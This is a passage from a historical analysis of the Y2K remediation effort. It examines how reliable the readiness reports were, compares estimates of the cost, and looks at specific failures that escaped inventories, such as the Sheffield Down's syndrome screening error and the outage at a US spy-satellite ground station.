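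In April 1998 the centres' managers reported that 60 percent of about 2,000 executive software products were ready for 2000. Auditors examined the detailed records from the sites they visited and found that no domain had finished replacing its executive software.

The difference had two causes. First, the managers counted a product as ready if a compliant version was available, even if nobody had installed it, so a supplier's statement about a new version could improve the centres' figures while the old version was still running. Second, installing the new version required the centre and the application's programmers to work together, because some applications depended on old versions.

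The other reason was that a domain needed all its products to be ready. Of the five products in the invented example below, A, B and C are ready, while D and E are not.

| Domain | Products it uses | Products not ready | Is the domain ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | A, B, D | D | No |
| Spare parts | A, C, E | E | No |
| Medical records | B, C, D | D | No |

Three of the five products are ready, or 60 percent, but none of the domains is. Replacing D would complete two domains. Similarly, the Air Force's domains on one make of mainframe were all held up by the same few products. The figure of zero therefore understated the work already done, and the 60 percent overstated it. The domains on IBM mainframes were worse off, because each contained products whose status nobody knew.

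Most of this detail was lost as the figures moved up to OMB. The agency that ran the megacenters reported 60 mission-critical systems, 7 of them compliant, and counted all 16 centres as one system. One of the services could report its application as compliant even though the software underneath it was not. The auditors concluded that no mission-critical system on the megacenters' mainframes was compliant, whatever its owner had reported.

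The department accepted the findings. The agency agreed to report on each domain, and officials prepared a policy to withhold money from any customer who had not signed a testing agreement by 1 October 1998.

In March 1999 OMB also began to ask whether whole public services would work, so agencies could no longer satisfy it just by saying that their own computers were ready. It named 42 "high-impact" programmes, such as food stamps and Medicare, and later added another. OMB made one agency responsible for each programme, as GAO had recommended almost a year earlier. That agency had to identify every partner the programme depended on, including state governments, and plan how to keep the whole programme running.

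### What outsiders found when they checked

In February 1999 the Senate committee compared self-reporting to "letting students grade their own tests". It judged the assessments unreliable for most industries, but acknowledged that such surveys were the most widely used measure of compliance. OMB's figures for the government had the same weakness, because they came mainly from agency reports that nobody had consistently checked.

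Auditors and contractors did check some of the claims:

| Claim | What the check found |
|---|---|
| Defense systems reported as compliant in November 1997 | The department's own units had not certified almost three-quarters of them |
| 15 Agriculture Department systems reported as compliant in May 1998 | They were replacements that the department was still developing or planning |
| 54 systems run by Medicare contractors, reported as compliant at the end of 1998 | None was ready |
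| 70 percent of data exchanges between federal and state governments compliant in early 1999 | GAO could not verify the figure, because the agency collecting the data refused access to its database |

These errors were not equally serious. A Defense system without a certificate might still have worked, since certification was a formal step that some units may have skipped. The Agriculture Department's unbuilt systems could not have processed any dates, and the department agreed to remove them from its count. The Medicare case is the most worrying because an independent contractor found serious problems in systems that the government had already declared finished.

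The checks do not give an error rate for the whole government, because auditors often went where they expected trouble. More than 130 internal audit reports covered Defense alone. But GAO concluded in April 1999 that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had effective controls for keeping its progress reports accurate. This suggests that self-reports could be reliable if an organisation checked them before sending them on.

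Verifying readiness reports took staff and authority. North Carolina's state auditor found that the state's Y2K office lacked the resources to verify what agencies told it. Vermont's auditor found that the state's chief information officer had no comprehensive list of state systems, so nobody could tell whether the state had checked them all. After GAO made recommendations in April 1998, federal agencies had to report to OMB each quarter on how they were arranging independent checks.

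### States, industries and small firms

Officials could rarely require organizations outside the federal government to report their readiness. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion set up more than 25 working groups for different parts of the economy, such as electricity and finance. In October 1998, the council's chair told the groups to start assessing their industries. They relied largely on trade associations to survey their members, and the council suggested core questions, including how much of each phase of the work the members had completed. The council published its first summary on 7 January 1999.

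The summary expressed growing confidence that there would be no large-scale failures in banking, power or telecommunications. GAO welcomed the summary but found the picture "substantially incomplete". The summary had no assessments for local police or shipping and no detailed figures for drinking water or health care. Some surveys had low response rates, and the companies that replied may have been better prepared than those that did not. GAO suggested that, if voluntary surveys did not produce the information, the council consider asking for a law requiring disclosure.

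Some organisations collected the information but would not publish it. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, surveyed airports outside North America and kept the results for its members. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, promised to publish reports on countries' progress and then dropped the plan.

Promising confidentiality did not guarantee realistic answers either. The Senate committee's staff promised it to the transport companies they surveyed in 1998, though few airlines or airports replied. Of the companies that did reply, 62 percent had not finished assessing their systems, yet 94 percent expected to complete their preparations on time. At least 56 percent therefore expected to finish on time without yet knowing how much work they had. The staff considered this too optimistic, and noted that these large companies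 were probably the best-prepared part of the industry.

State governments reported their progress in different units. In a spring 1999 survey by their association of information officers, 17 states said they had completed more than 75 percent of the work on their mission-critical systems, and another 17 reported between 50 and 74 percent. But six states had counted something other than systems, such as projects, business activities or applications. As with the SSA's modules, changing the unit could change a state's percentage without changing its readiness.

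Small firms were the hardest group to survey because there were so many of them. William Dennis of the National Federation of Independent Business, a trade association, described their position to senators in October 1998:

| Position of small US firms | Share |
|---|---|
| Unaware of the problem | One-fifth |
| Taking action | One-fifth |
| Planning to act | One-fifth |
| Aware, but not planning to act before 2000 | Two-fifths |

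The Senate committee put the group in the last row at more than 40 percent of 14 million businesses, or at least 5.6 million firms. Dennis estimated that only about 330,000 of them, or about 6 percent, depended so heavily on computers that a failure would effectively close them until they fixed it. Doing nothing could be a sensible choice for a shop that used its one computer to type letters. The survey measured what owners planned to do, and the number of inactive firms was not enough by itself to predict how small businesses would fare.

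Gartner Group used surveys to predict Y2K failures, collecting data from 15,000 companies in 87 countries and updating them every 90 days. In October 1998 it reported that 23 percent of companies and government agencies had not begun any Y2K work, and that 83 percent of these were small companies. It predicted that 30 to 50 percent of companies worldwide would have at least one mission-critical failure, but only 15 percent of those in the United States. Gartner's definition of such a failure included a business shutdown, a health hazard or a considerable loss of revenue. The senators could not see how Gartner had worked out a failure rate from a company's answers.

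### Reports from whole countries

National governments also had reasons to keep quiet. Many of the least prepared countries depended on foreign investment, and the Senate committee noted that bad news might drive investors away. When the World Bank informally surveyed 127 countries in June 1998, 18 had a national Y2K programme, 28 said they were working on the problem, and 16 were only aware of it. The bank got no conclusive data from the other 65, just over half of the countries surveyed.

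The European Commission complained in December 1998 that it lacked information on some industries and public bodies in its member countries, but it made an exception for Britain. Tony Blair, the prime minister, had wanted the British government's Action 2000 campaign to recruit 30,000 "bugbusters", but only about 100 had come forward by the middle of September. The Senate committee took this as a reason to doubt that Action 2000 could get private firms to act.

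Consultants filled some of the gaps with indirect measures. Cap Gemini, for example, compared countries by how much of their estimated Y2K budget they had spent. This made anyone who underestimated the job look further along. A company that expects to spend $20 million and has spent $10 million appears to be halfway through. If it then discovers that it needs $80 million, it appears to have done only an eighth of the work, although it now understands the problem better. Companies in Spain raised their estimates by a similar factor between April and October 1998, from 22 to 99 percent of a year's spending on information technology.

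Different methods could also give the same country very different ratings. Howard Rubin, a computer scientist, scored countries on their progress against schedule, with 1.00 meaning on time. Japan scored 0.85, the same as Britain and Canada. Gartner put Britain and Canada in its best group, where it expected 15 percent of companies and government agencies to have a mission-critical failure. It put Japan in a group where it expected 50 percent to have one.

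The UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center collected reports directly from the officials in charge of each country's Y2K work. By the end of 1999, 159 countries had agreed to report their status before and after the rollover. In its final report, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) defended self-reporting, finding that these officials had "almost invariably" predicted the outcome more accurately than outside organisations.

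The center gave two main reasons. Coordinators knew the public would hold them responsible for the results, so they tended to be cautious. Outsiders often worked from old information, since governments took weeks or months to collect, check and publish their figures. In late 1999, many outside forecasters had not noticed how much work countries had recently finished.

This is a fair reply to the consultants, but the center was not neutral. It existed to support the coordinators, who reviewed a draft of its report and supplied much of its information about failures. Its test of accuracy was also easy for optimists to pass. Serious disruption was rare everywhere, so a coordinator who predicted a smooth rollover would have been right even without checking any systems.

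The center's finding is also consistent with what American auditors found. The coordinators were predicting whether essential services would keep running, while the auditors were checking whether particular systems were as ready as their owners claimed. A department could be wrong about a system's readiness and still deliver its services, because staff might repair the system later or work around the fault.

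The center's best example of reliable information came from a customer reporting on its supplier, rather than from a self-report. In 1999 some people feared that Y2K failures would interrupt Russian supplies of natural gas. The Finnish gas company, which bought all its gas from Russia, publicly dismissed these fears and turned out to be right. It knew the supply closely and had a great deal to lose if it was wrong.

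## What the effort cost and how much went on the inventory

The U.S. Office of Management and Budget's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999), its last quarterly Y2K report before the rollover, puts the cost of federal agencies' work at $8.38 billion for fiscal years 1996 to 2000. The Defense Department accounted for $3.6 billion of this and the Treasury for $1.7 billion. Private firms did not have to report their costs to OMB, so all totals that include private spending are estimates.

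### The main estimates

The Commerce Department put the total U.S. cost at about $100 billion. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999) based this figure on two other estimates. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Board used companies' SEC filings to estimate $65 billion for 1998 to 2000, though they thought their method probably underestimated the cost to business. The market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) surveyed about 2,200 companies and small businesses in early 1999 and estimated $114 billion for 1995 to 2001.

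For the three years that both estimates cover, IDC's figure is $66 billion, almost the same as the Federal Reserve's. Since one came from filings and the other from surveys, this is fairly good evidence that $100 billion is about right. Some of the agreement may be luck, though. The Federal Reserve's analysts allowed $10 billion for the federal government, while agencies reported only $7.5 billion to OMB for fiscal years 1998 to 2000. Brown and Campbell were confident only that the national total would be at least $50 billion and was unlikely to exceed $150 billion.

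IDC later produced higher figures in Project Magellan, a study that interviewed 10,000 companies in 17 countries, according to Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers*. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem gives the results as $320 billion worldwide, including $134 billion in the United States. It also cites a Gartner Group estimate of $150 to $225 billion for the United States, without explaining how Gartner arrived at it.

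| Who made the estimate | What it covered | Amount | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB | 24 largest federal agencies, 1996–2000 | $8.38 billion | Agencies' own reports |
| Federal Reserve Board analysts | United States, 1998–2000 | $65 billion | Company filings for the business share |
| Brown and Campbell | United States, 1995–2001 | About $100 billion | Judgement based on the Federal Reserve and IDC estimates |
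| IDC, October 1999 | United States, 1995–2001 | $114 billion | Surveys |
| IDC, Project Magellan | United States | $134 billion | Interviews |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150–225 billion | Not explained |
| IDC, Project Magellan | World | $320 billion | Interviews |

Other estimates of worldwide Y2K spending had less support. On 1 January 2000, John Koskinen of the President's Council told reporters that the world had spent $200 billion, half of it in the United States, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999). A day later, Karl's *When does the new millennium begin?* (2000) attributed a figure of half a trillion dollars to him.

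According to Tech Monitor, Gartner had forecast several years earlier that the repairs could cost $300 to $600 billion. Later sources gave similar figures as the actual cost. Smith's Irish Times article *Y2K*, written ten years afterwards, cites $600 billion from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ and close to $300 billion from Peter de Jager, the consultant who had helped to raise the alarm in 1993. Thomas gives $300 to $500 billion, but warns that the evidence for it is poor.

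A rough check makes the top of this range hard to believe. The Senate committee thought the United States had a quarter of the world's computer assets, while GAO put the US share of computer capacity at close to half. If every country had spent as much relative to its computers as the United States did, IDC's $114 billion would imply a world total of between about $230 billion and $460 billion. Most analysts thought countries such as Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person than the United States.

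### Spending per telephone

The International Y2K Cooperation Center also used IDC's data to compare countries, but its figure of $34 billion for the United States covered only 1999. IDC had divided its October 1999 estimate by year, so we can check whether $34 billion fits with the later total of $134 billion. The last column below raises each year's estimate by the same proportion to reach that total.

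| Year | IDC's October 1999 estimate ($ billion) | Scaled up to $134 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 1996 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| 1997 | 27.3 | 32.1 |
| 1998 | 31.9 | 37.5 |
| 1999 | 28.9 | 34.0 |
| 2000 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| 2001 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Total | 114.0 | 134.0 |

The scaled figure for 1999 matches the center's exactly. That could be a coincidence, since IDC may have revised some years more than others, but the two figures are compatible.

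The center wanted to adjust for the number of digital systems in each country but had little reliable data on this. It used telephone lines as a substitute, dividing each country's spending in 1999 by its number of lines in 1997. In the passage that Thomas quotes, this gives about $195 per line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. Across 50 countries, the figure ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The center concluded that countries more dependent on computers had spent proportionately more on fixing them.

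The number of telephone lines is a crude proxy for the number of computers. If Sweden had more computers per telephone line than Bulgaria, it would appear to have spent more per system even if it had not. The index also compares amounts in dollars, so a country with lower wages would score lower for the same work.

Using a single year causes a larger problem. By IDC's October estimate, the United States had done 70 percent of its spending before 1999. Its spending over all seven years was $134 billion, or about $780 per line. If Italy, which started late, did 60 percent of its spending in 1999, its total would be about $160 per line, and the American figure would be almost five times the Italian one instead of twice. The index therefore probably understates how much more the early starters spent.

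### The price of a line of code

Late starters spent less partly because the price of repairing software fell. Organisations often estimated their costs by multiplying their lines of code by a standard rate. According to the Senate committee, a common rate was $1 per line, which covered assessment, repair and testing. The Cooperation Center gives a range of $1 to $2 per line for mainframe business software in 1996. People expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above $4 by 1998, but it eventually fell to "only a few pennies" as automated tools improved.

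The railway company Union Pacific had 7,000 COBOL programs with 12 million lines of code. According to Brown and Campbell, the company estimated that converting them would take 200,000 hours, or 100 people working for a year. The table applies the quoted rates to this code, taking "a few pennies" as 3 cents.

| Rate per line | Where the rate comes from | Cost of 12 million lines | Cost per hour if the work took 200,000 hours |
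|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | Low estimate in 1996 | $12 million | $60 |
| $2 | High estimate in 1996 | $24 million | $120 |
| $4 | Forecast for 1998 | $48 million | $240 |
| 3 cents | After the tools improved | $360,000 | $1.80 |

Nobody could hire programmers for $1.80 an hour, so the lowest rate makes sense only if the tools removed most of the labour. At $60 an hour, $360,000 would pay for 6,000 hours, or three people for a year instead of 100. Each would have to process 2,000 lines an hour, compared with 60 in Union Pacific's plan. That pace is plausible for running a tool and reviewing what it flagged, but probably not for testing the programs as well. The few pennies may therefore have covered only the conversion. If so, the full cost per line fell by less than the rates did.

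The earlier rates can be checked against the Social Security Administration's costs. The agency reported to OMB costs of $39.5 million, or about $1.30 for each of its roughly 30 million lines of code. This rate is approximate because the reported costs leave out work before fiscal year 1996 and may include expenses other than software.

Late starters also had less equipment to investigate. The center explains that at first nobody knew where in power stations, telephone systems or lifts the faulty processors might be. Early starters tested widely and found that serious risks were confined to a few situations, and others could then use their results. But a manager in 1996 could not have counted on any of this, because the forecast then was that waiting would at least double the price.

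### What counted as a Y2K cost

Replacement systems were the hardest item to classify. Suppose a firm planned to buy a $5 million accounting system in 2001, but bought it in 1998 because the old one could not handle 2000. It could report a Y2K cost of $5 million, or nothing, since it would have bought the system anyway. An economist might count only the cost of spending the money three years early, about $1 million at 6 percent interest. Brown and Campbell acknowledge that Y2K spending was often difficult to separate from normal maintenance and upgrades.

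The estimates did not all cover the same costs. IDC's October estimate included Y2K-related hardware and software, but left out legal fees and chips in non-computer equipment. OMB told agencies to include non-computer equipment such as air conditioning, but to leave out replacements that they would have made in the normal life of a system. OMB also excluded the federal share of the cost of state systems. The 43 states that supplied a figure were spending more than $3.3 billion in total, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *States spending more than $3 billion on Y2K problem* (1999).

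Staff time was also hard to count. In ESJ's *Sooner or Later, It Adds up to Real Money* (1998), IDC's research director, Thomas Oleson, says that companies took the money for Y2K from other projects instead of increasing their computing budgets. If a firm moved a salaried programmer from a new sales system to date repairs, its spending stayed the same but the sales system was delayed. A survey of extra spending would miss this. A survey of computing budgets could also miss the hours that factory engineers spent checking machines and managers spent writing to suppliers.

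Estimates of the share of their budgets that firms spent on Y2K varied widely. IDC estimated that Y2K took about 3 percent of the world's computing spending between 1995 and 2001. ESJ's *Y2K World Status Update* (1999) gives 5 percent of firms' budgets in 1997 and 15 to 30 percent in 1998. IDC at the time put worldwide Y2K spending over the seven years at $297 billion, which implies computing budgets of nearly $1.5 trillion a year. Fifteen percent of that would be about $220 billion in 1998 alone, almost three-quarters of IDC's seven-year total. The higher percentages must describe a much narrower set of firms or budgets, unless one of the estimates is badly wrong.

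Even the federal total was partly guesswork. GAO asked the 24 large agencies how they had tracked their costs for fiscal years 1996 to 1998:

- Seven reported actual costs.
- Five reported a mixture of actual costs and estimates. Some knew what they had paid contractors, for example, but estimated the cost of their own staff.
- Nine had not tracked the costs separately. The Interior Department explained that nobody had ever required it to.
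- Three did not explain how they had tracked them.

Route Fifty's *GAO* (1999) identifies the last three as Agriculture, State and the Treasury. Together they accounted for a quarter of OMB's final total.

The same article describes a dispute over whether agencies had spent Y2K money on other things. The office of Dick Armey, the House majority leader, said GAO had found such spending. An OMB spokeswoman called the claim "pure fiction". But OMB's December report listed $143.7 million in "non-Y2K costs" that the Y2K emergency fund had paid for at the Transportation and Treasury departments. This was not necessarily misuse, because Congress had directed that the fund cover some items from agencies' ordinary budget requests. OMB left these costs out of its Y2K total, but a total based on the emergency money would have included them.

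Australia's official estimate of A$12 billion for the whole economy is open to similar doubt. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, suspects it was too high, because the national government's programme cost only A$544 million. Quiggin was a critic of the whole effort, but the comparison is reasonable. In the United States, federal spending was about 8 percent of Brown and Campbell's $100 billion national total. The same share in Australia would imply a total of about A$6.5 billion.

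### The cost of finding systems

None of these estimates gives a separate figure for the inventory. Brown and Campbell write that searching for errors and testing the repairs made up most of the cost, and that the repairs were relatively cheap. They add that, according to some experts, testing could take up to half of the total. If testing took half and repairs took a fifth, for example, 30 percent would be left for searching, but that would cover searching code for dates and diagnosing equipment as well as listing the systems.

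OMB's figures are broken down by agency and year, but not by phase. GAO did sort the civilian agencies' plans for emergency money by activity, as of May 1999:

| Planned use | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repair, testing and putting systems into use | $720 million | 42% |
| Other, mainly new personal computers and network equipment | $655 million | 38% |
| Outreach to other organisations | $137 million | 8% |
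| Independent checks | $98 million | 6% |
| Contingency planning | $77 million | 4% |
| Embedded systems | $36 million | 2% |

The table has no row for assessment, the phase that included the inventory. Agencies were supposed to have finished that phase long before then, so these plans are little guide to what it cost.

OMB's yearly figures allow a rough estimate of the inventory's share of federal Y2K spending. By the end of fiscal year 1997, in September, agencies had spent $880 million, or 10.5 percent of their eventual total. Awareness and assessment would have taken that same share if they had used all the money spent by then and none afterward. Some of it had already paid for repairs, which would make the share smaller, but the agencies still working on assessment that August accounted for most of the expected cost, and their later assessment work would make it larger. The inventory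 was only one part of assessment, so it probably took less than a tenth of recorded federal spending, though the figures do not rule out a higher share.

The proportion could be higher on a single site. In ABB's account of the Draugen oil platform, updating the inventory took two of the nine weeks of work, or 22 percent. The nine weeks did not include repairs.

Spending records probably understate the inventory's share. Contractors invoiced for testing, but much of the inventory work consisted of asking existing staff what they had and getting them to fill in forms, and many agencies did not track that labour.

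## What the search missed

A system that failed in January 2000 had not necessarily been missing from an inventory. There were at least five ways for a fault to escape:

- nobody had listed the system
- the owner had listed it but wrongly judged it compliant
- a repair had broken it
- it worked alone but failed when it exchanged dates with another system
- the owner knew about the fault and left it.

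Only an unlisted system is a gap in the inventory, because in the other cases someone had found the system and the mistake came later.

The final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem has the longest official list of incidents, covering the United States and more than 60 other countries and territories. Thomas gives another list. Most entries in the two lists describe a symptom in a line or two. For example, the committee reports that the security system at a federal building in Omaha froze with the doors open, but does not mention whether anybody had checked it beforehand. The table sorts a few of these incidents as far as the evidence allows.

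| How the fault escaped | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Never listed | None confirmed | |
| Wrongly cleared | None confirmed | |
| Broken by a repair | Utility bills in Manatee County, Florida | Changes intended as Y2K fixes put wrong data on the bills, and 20,000 customers got correct ones a month late |
| Failed between systems | Weather displays for US pilots | One system sent data with the year 2010, which led to the rejection of official weather data |
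| Known and left | Toronto's bus timetable service | The city abandoned the system instead of fixing it |

The two empty rows do not mean such cases were rare. An owner could usually see that a repair had gone wrong, but confirming that a system had never been listed required somebody to compare the failure with the old inventory and publish the result.

### Wrong risk results from PathLAN

The Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, used a computer system called PathLAN to estimate a pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The system combined blood test results with her age, weight and length of pregnancy. PathLAN handled age incorrectly from 4 January to 24 May 2000. *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* (Herbert, 2000) reports that the hospital tested 4,000 women from nine hospitals in this period and wrongly told 154 of them that they were at low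 risk.

Most of the 154 were over 35, and the risk rises with age. One 32-year-old woman had been told her risk was 1 in 570, which the hospital later recalculated as 1 in 150. She then had to decide whether to have amniocentesis, a follow-up test that can cause a miscarriage, much later in her pregnancy than she would have.

Four of the women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*. The newspaper summarises an inquiry report, which concluded that the service's earlier success had made staff overconfident. They noticed odd results but put them down to a change in the mix of women being tested.

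This was the kind of believable wrong answer that IBM had warned about. Nobody could tell from a risk of 1 in 570 that the age behind it was wrong. The totals gave a better clue, because 154 women who belonged in the high-risk group were left out of it over 20 weeks, or about eight a week. A routine audit finally exposed the error.

Thomas gives a different account, in which a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. This is hard to reconcile with the dates, because the 154 women were still between 18 and 35 weeks pregnant when the hospital announced the error.

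Neither newspaper article explains why the hospital's Y2K checks did not catch the fault in PathLAN. The hospital may have left the system off its inventory, accepted an assurance from the supplier, or tested it and missed the fault. Herbert mentions that no other British hospital used the system for this purpose, so the Northern General could not have relied on another hospital's test of the same calculation. Moving the clock forward would not have revealed the fault unless the testers also used a sample patient whose correct risk they already knew.

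### The repair that disabled a satellite ground station

At midnight Greenwich Mean Time on 31 December 1999 (7 p.m. in Washington), a US ground station lost the ability to process data from spy satellites, although the satellites were still under control and still sending it. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) of 4 January, Deputy Secretary John Hamre called this the one significant failure among 2,101 mission-critical systems that the department had repaired.

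The inventory had worked in this case, since staff had found and repaired the system. Kenneth Bacon, the Department of Defense's spokesman, explained the failure in the *DoD News Briefing* (2000) of 13 January. Engineers had tested the repair in sections, and each section passed. Testing them all together would have meant stopping a system that collected intelligence around the clock, and the department had decided against this. When the sections first ran together, at the rollover, one was incompatible with another.

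Reporters questioned that decision. One asked why the engineers had not switched to the backup procedure while they tested the main system. Hamre replied that the backup relied on the same components. Another pointed out that if other intelligence systems could cover for this one, as Bacon insisted, they could have done so during a planned test. Bacon answered that the department had expected the repair to work and, all else being equal, preferred to keep the system running. He would not say whether a planned outage would have been better.

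The length of the outage was also disputed. Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch* reports a claim by the *Chicago Tribune* that the failure had all but blinded the photographic satellites for nearly three days. Bacon denied it. *Blind Spy* (Randle, 2000) cites officials who said the backup took a couple of hours to set up. Hamre said it was running by 11:45 p.m., which would allow a gap of up to four and three-quarter hours. The backup began at about 50 percent of normal capacity and reached about 90 percent before engineers restored the main system on the afternoon of Sunday 2 January. So the station processed nothing for a few hours and worked at reduced capacity for most of two days.

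The department lost some data permanently but judged the effect insignificant. Bacon compared the outage to interruptions from weather, which happened fairly regularly. But Dino Brugioni, who had spent more than 40 years at the CIA's photo interpretation centre, told Inside the Pentagon that he could not remember ever needing a backup system to process images. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists thought the failure would have been a real problem during a military crisis, and told Randle it had been "a slow weekend".

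Other organisations also caused failures while trying to prevent them. *Y2K Redux* (Neumann, 2020), a computer scientist's list of date problems, includes a 1999 test that spilled sewage in Los Angeles and an upgrade that left 2,000 London Electricity customers without power for days. According to the Senate committee, a telephone company in Milwaukee introduced so many errors into its directory's government listings when it updated its software for Y2K that it agreed to reprint them.

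Establishing that a repair was to blame could take months. Neumann's entry on the Berlin fire department's dispatching system, which failed at the rollover, cites a series of reports. An early one blamed faulty network cards, and a later one concluded that a Y2K repair had failed because different parts of the system handled leading zeros in dates in different ways.

### Wind-shear alerts and clocks that disagreed

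The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had equipment at airports to warn of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction that can be dangerous to aircraft near the ground. At the rollover, this equipment displayed error messages at Tampa, Denver, Atlanta, Orlando, Chicago O'Hare and St. Louis, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Y2K Malfunctions*. The Senate committee puts the number at eight. Technicians restarted the computers at each site, and Thomas reports that the last one was working normally in just over two hours. The FAA said none of its malfunctions that night had compromised safety.

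No published account gives the cause. The computers worked after a restart, when the date was already in 2000, so they could evidently handle the new year, and the fault probably lay in the change from 1999 to 2000. If so, a tester would have missed it by setting the clock to January 2000 and switching the equipment on, but could have caught it by setting the clock to just before midnight on December 31, 1999, and waiting.

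The FAA had taken precautions. In the autumn of 1999, as GAO (1999) told Congress, the agency was controlling changes to systems it had already certified so that they would not introduce new faults. Two contractors were also searching the code of selected compliant systems again. The FAA had also tested repaired air traffic systems live at Denver, one of the airports where the alerts later failed, but it is unclear whether the test included the wind-shear equipment.

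The FAA was still finding faults in the last days of December. *FAA finds, fixes minor Y2K glitch*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, describes a repair to the main computers at 21 air traffic control centres. If one storage device failed at the exact moment of the rollover, the computer could restart and aircraft data could disappear from controllers' screens. A test that set the clock forward would not have exposed this fault unless somebody had also made the device fail at midnight.

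In Britain, a failure occurred between two connected systems. Thomas, the final auditor of the Y2K programme at the country's air traffic service, describes equipment that measured how far pilots could see along a runway. At 4 a.m. on 1 January, it made a routine check with a master computer, found that their dates differed, and shut down. The weather was good and nobody was flying. Thomas does not say which system had the wrong date, or whether both had passed their own tests. The two systems had not compared dates since midnight, so a test that ended soon after the rollover would have missed the failure.

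### Known faults and upgrades that nobody installed

Some owners deliberately left faults in place. The Senate committee notes that organisations had postponed repairs to systems that were not mission-critical, which was a sensible use of limited time if they had ranked their systems correctly. Nigeria disconnected non-compliant telephone companies so that their faults would not affect others. Guam processed several kinds of welfare claim by hand.

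The committee also found that most repairs outside the United States were temporary clock rollbacks. The operator of Iraq's oil export pipeline, for example, set back the clock on its control system. A rollback avoided a failure in January but left the fault in place.

In several other cases, the supplier had already found and fixed the fault, but the customer had not installed the new version:

- Shops that had not installed a free upgrade to CyberCash software charged their customers' credit cards more than once. Thomas describes similar charges that some banks repeated every day until somebody installed the repair.
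- A small trucking firm in Portland could not open any of its accounts because it had not upgraded its BizWorks software.
- Lifts and air conditioning in government buildings in Kazakhstan stopped working because nobody had installed upgrades from the manufacturer, Johnson Controls.

The record does not show whether these customers had decided to wait, had forgotten, or had never heard about the upgrade. A shop owner who had never made an inventory might not have known that the shop used CyberCash. Even if the supplier had a complete list of its faulty products, its customers might not have known they were at risk. Managers at the Defense Megacenters had made a related mistake when they counted uninstalled software as ready.

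### The claim of 15 nuclear shutdowns

Thomas's list includes "15 nuclear reactor shut-downs" in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. His source was a news story from 2 January 2000 that had since disappeared from its website. The claim also appears in Neumann's list, but it comes from a comment by Thomas, so it is not independent support.

The Senate committee's report describes much milder trouble:

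| Country | Nuclear incidents in the Senate committee's list |
|---|---|
| United States | Minor faults in non-safety systems at seven plants, quickly fixed |
| Spain | Problems with non-critical computers at two power stations |
| Japan | Faults in weather monitoring at the Shika plant and in an electrical substation at Onagawa, among others |
| Ukraine | A system failure that cut a plant's power generation by 45 percent |

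None of these entries mentions a reactor shutting down. They cover at least 12 plants in the same four countries, so the figure of 15 may have started as a count of plants with any kind of computer problem, though this is a guess. The committee also could not verify its own entries. But a missing web page is not enough support for a claim of 15 shutdowns, and the official list contradicts that claim for the United States, where the committee was best placed to know.

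According to Thomas, a Swedish reactor shut down during a test in mid-1998, to the surprise of officials. The utility had set the reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut it down because they could not recognise the date.

### Why there is no full count

The Senate committee doubted that anyone would ever know the full extent of Y2K failures, because companies and countries had no incentive to report them. It found that 32 countries, including Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Germany and Norway, had reported no incidents on the International Y2K Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them.

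The committee's list cites surveys in which about 5 percent of private British firms had computer failures. In France, more than 15 percent of small businesses had malfunctions in their finance, personnel or production systems. If these surveys were representative, they imply thousands of failures that no official list described.

The 32 governments were not necessarily lying. GAO explained to Congress in January 2000 that the center's website focused on problems that reduced the capacity of a whole sector, such as energy or telecommunications. Cash registers had failed at 7-Eleven shops in Norway, but a Norwegian official could truthfully report that the country's essential services were normal.

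The American reporting system had a similar threshold. From 28 December to 7 January, agencies, states and industry groups reported twice a day to a federal Information Coordination Center. They rated their status as green for normal, yellow for reduced capacity, or red for significantly reduced capacity. They could describe minor faults in a remarks section, but the center's director called their use of it "mixed". John Koskinen of the President's Council said on 3 January that some private companies were probably having problems and not telling the center.

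Official reporting also ended too soon to catch slow failures. The coordination center stopped full operations on 7 January, apart from a planned return for the leap day, and the Senate committee published its final report and disbanded on 29 February. The PathLAN error began on 4 January and lasted until 24 May, so both bodies had finished their main work before the hospital knew anything was wrong.

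Some lists also included too much. The Senate committee warned that it could not attribute each incident to Y2K. Its examples include a fault in Minneapolis's emergency telephone system on 30 January, which the committee attributed to a system upgrade. The committee also listed South Korea under two names and apparently included the same loss of heating and hot water under both. GAO found that some reports were false, including one on the internet about a hospital dispensing system.

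Even a perfect count of failures would not show how complete the inventories had been, because listed devices could also fail if they were repaired badly. Suppose a company has 10,000 devices and lists 9,000 of them. If 0.4 percent of all devices are faulty, about the rate at Kraft's factories on the more likely reading, the 1,000 unlisted devices include 4 faulty ones, which all fail. The listed devices include 36 faulty ones, and if the company gets one in ten of those repairs wrong, about 4 of them fail too.

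The company has therefore missed a tenth of its devices and has about eight failures, half from devices missing from the inventory and half from bad repairs. With a complete inventory and the same repairs, it would have had about four. An outsider who hears of one or two failures cannot tell whether the inventory was complete. The other 996 unlisted devices work normally, so nobody has any reason to notice that the inventory missed them.

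A second search is a better test of an inventory than waiting for failures, because it can also find missed devices that work. The microprocessors that staff missed at Pennzoil, for example, had no Y2K faults, so if the company had only waited for failures, it would have concluded that its first survey was complete.

The Defense Department's record of one significant failure among 2,101 repaired systems has the same limitation. It is evidence that the repairs were good, but it covers only systems the department had found. Hamre said the department had also modified 4,000 to 5,000 less critical systems and had only a handful of problems with them. Those figures also leave out any system that nobody had listed.

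### Repairs that expired

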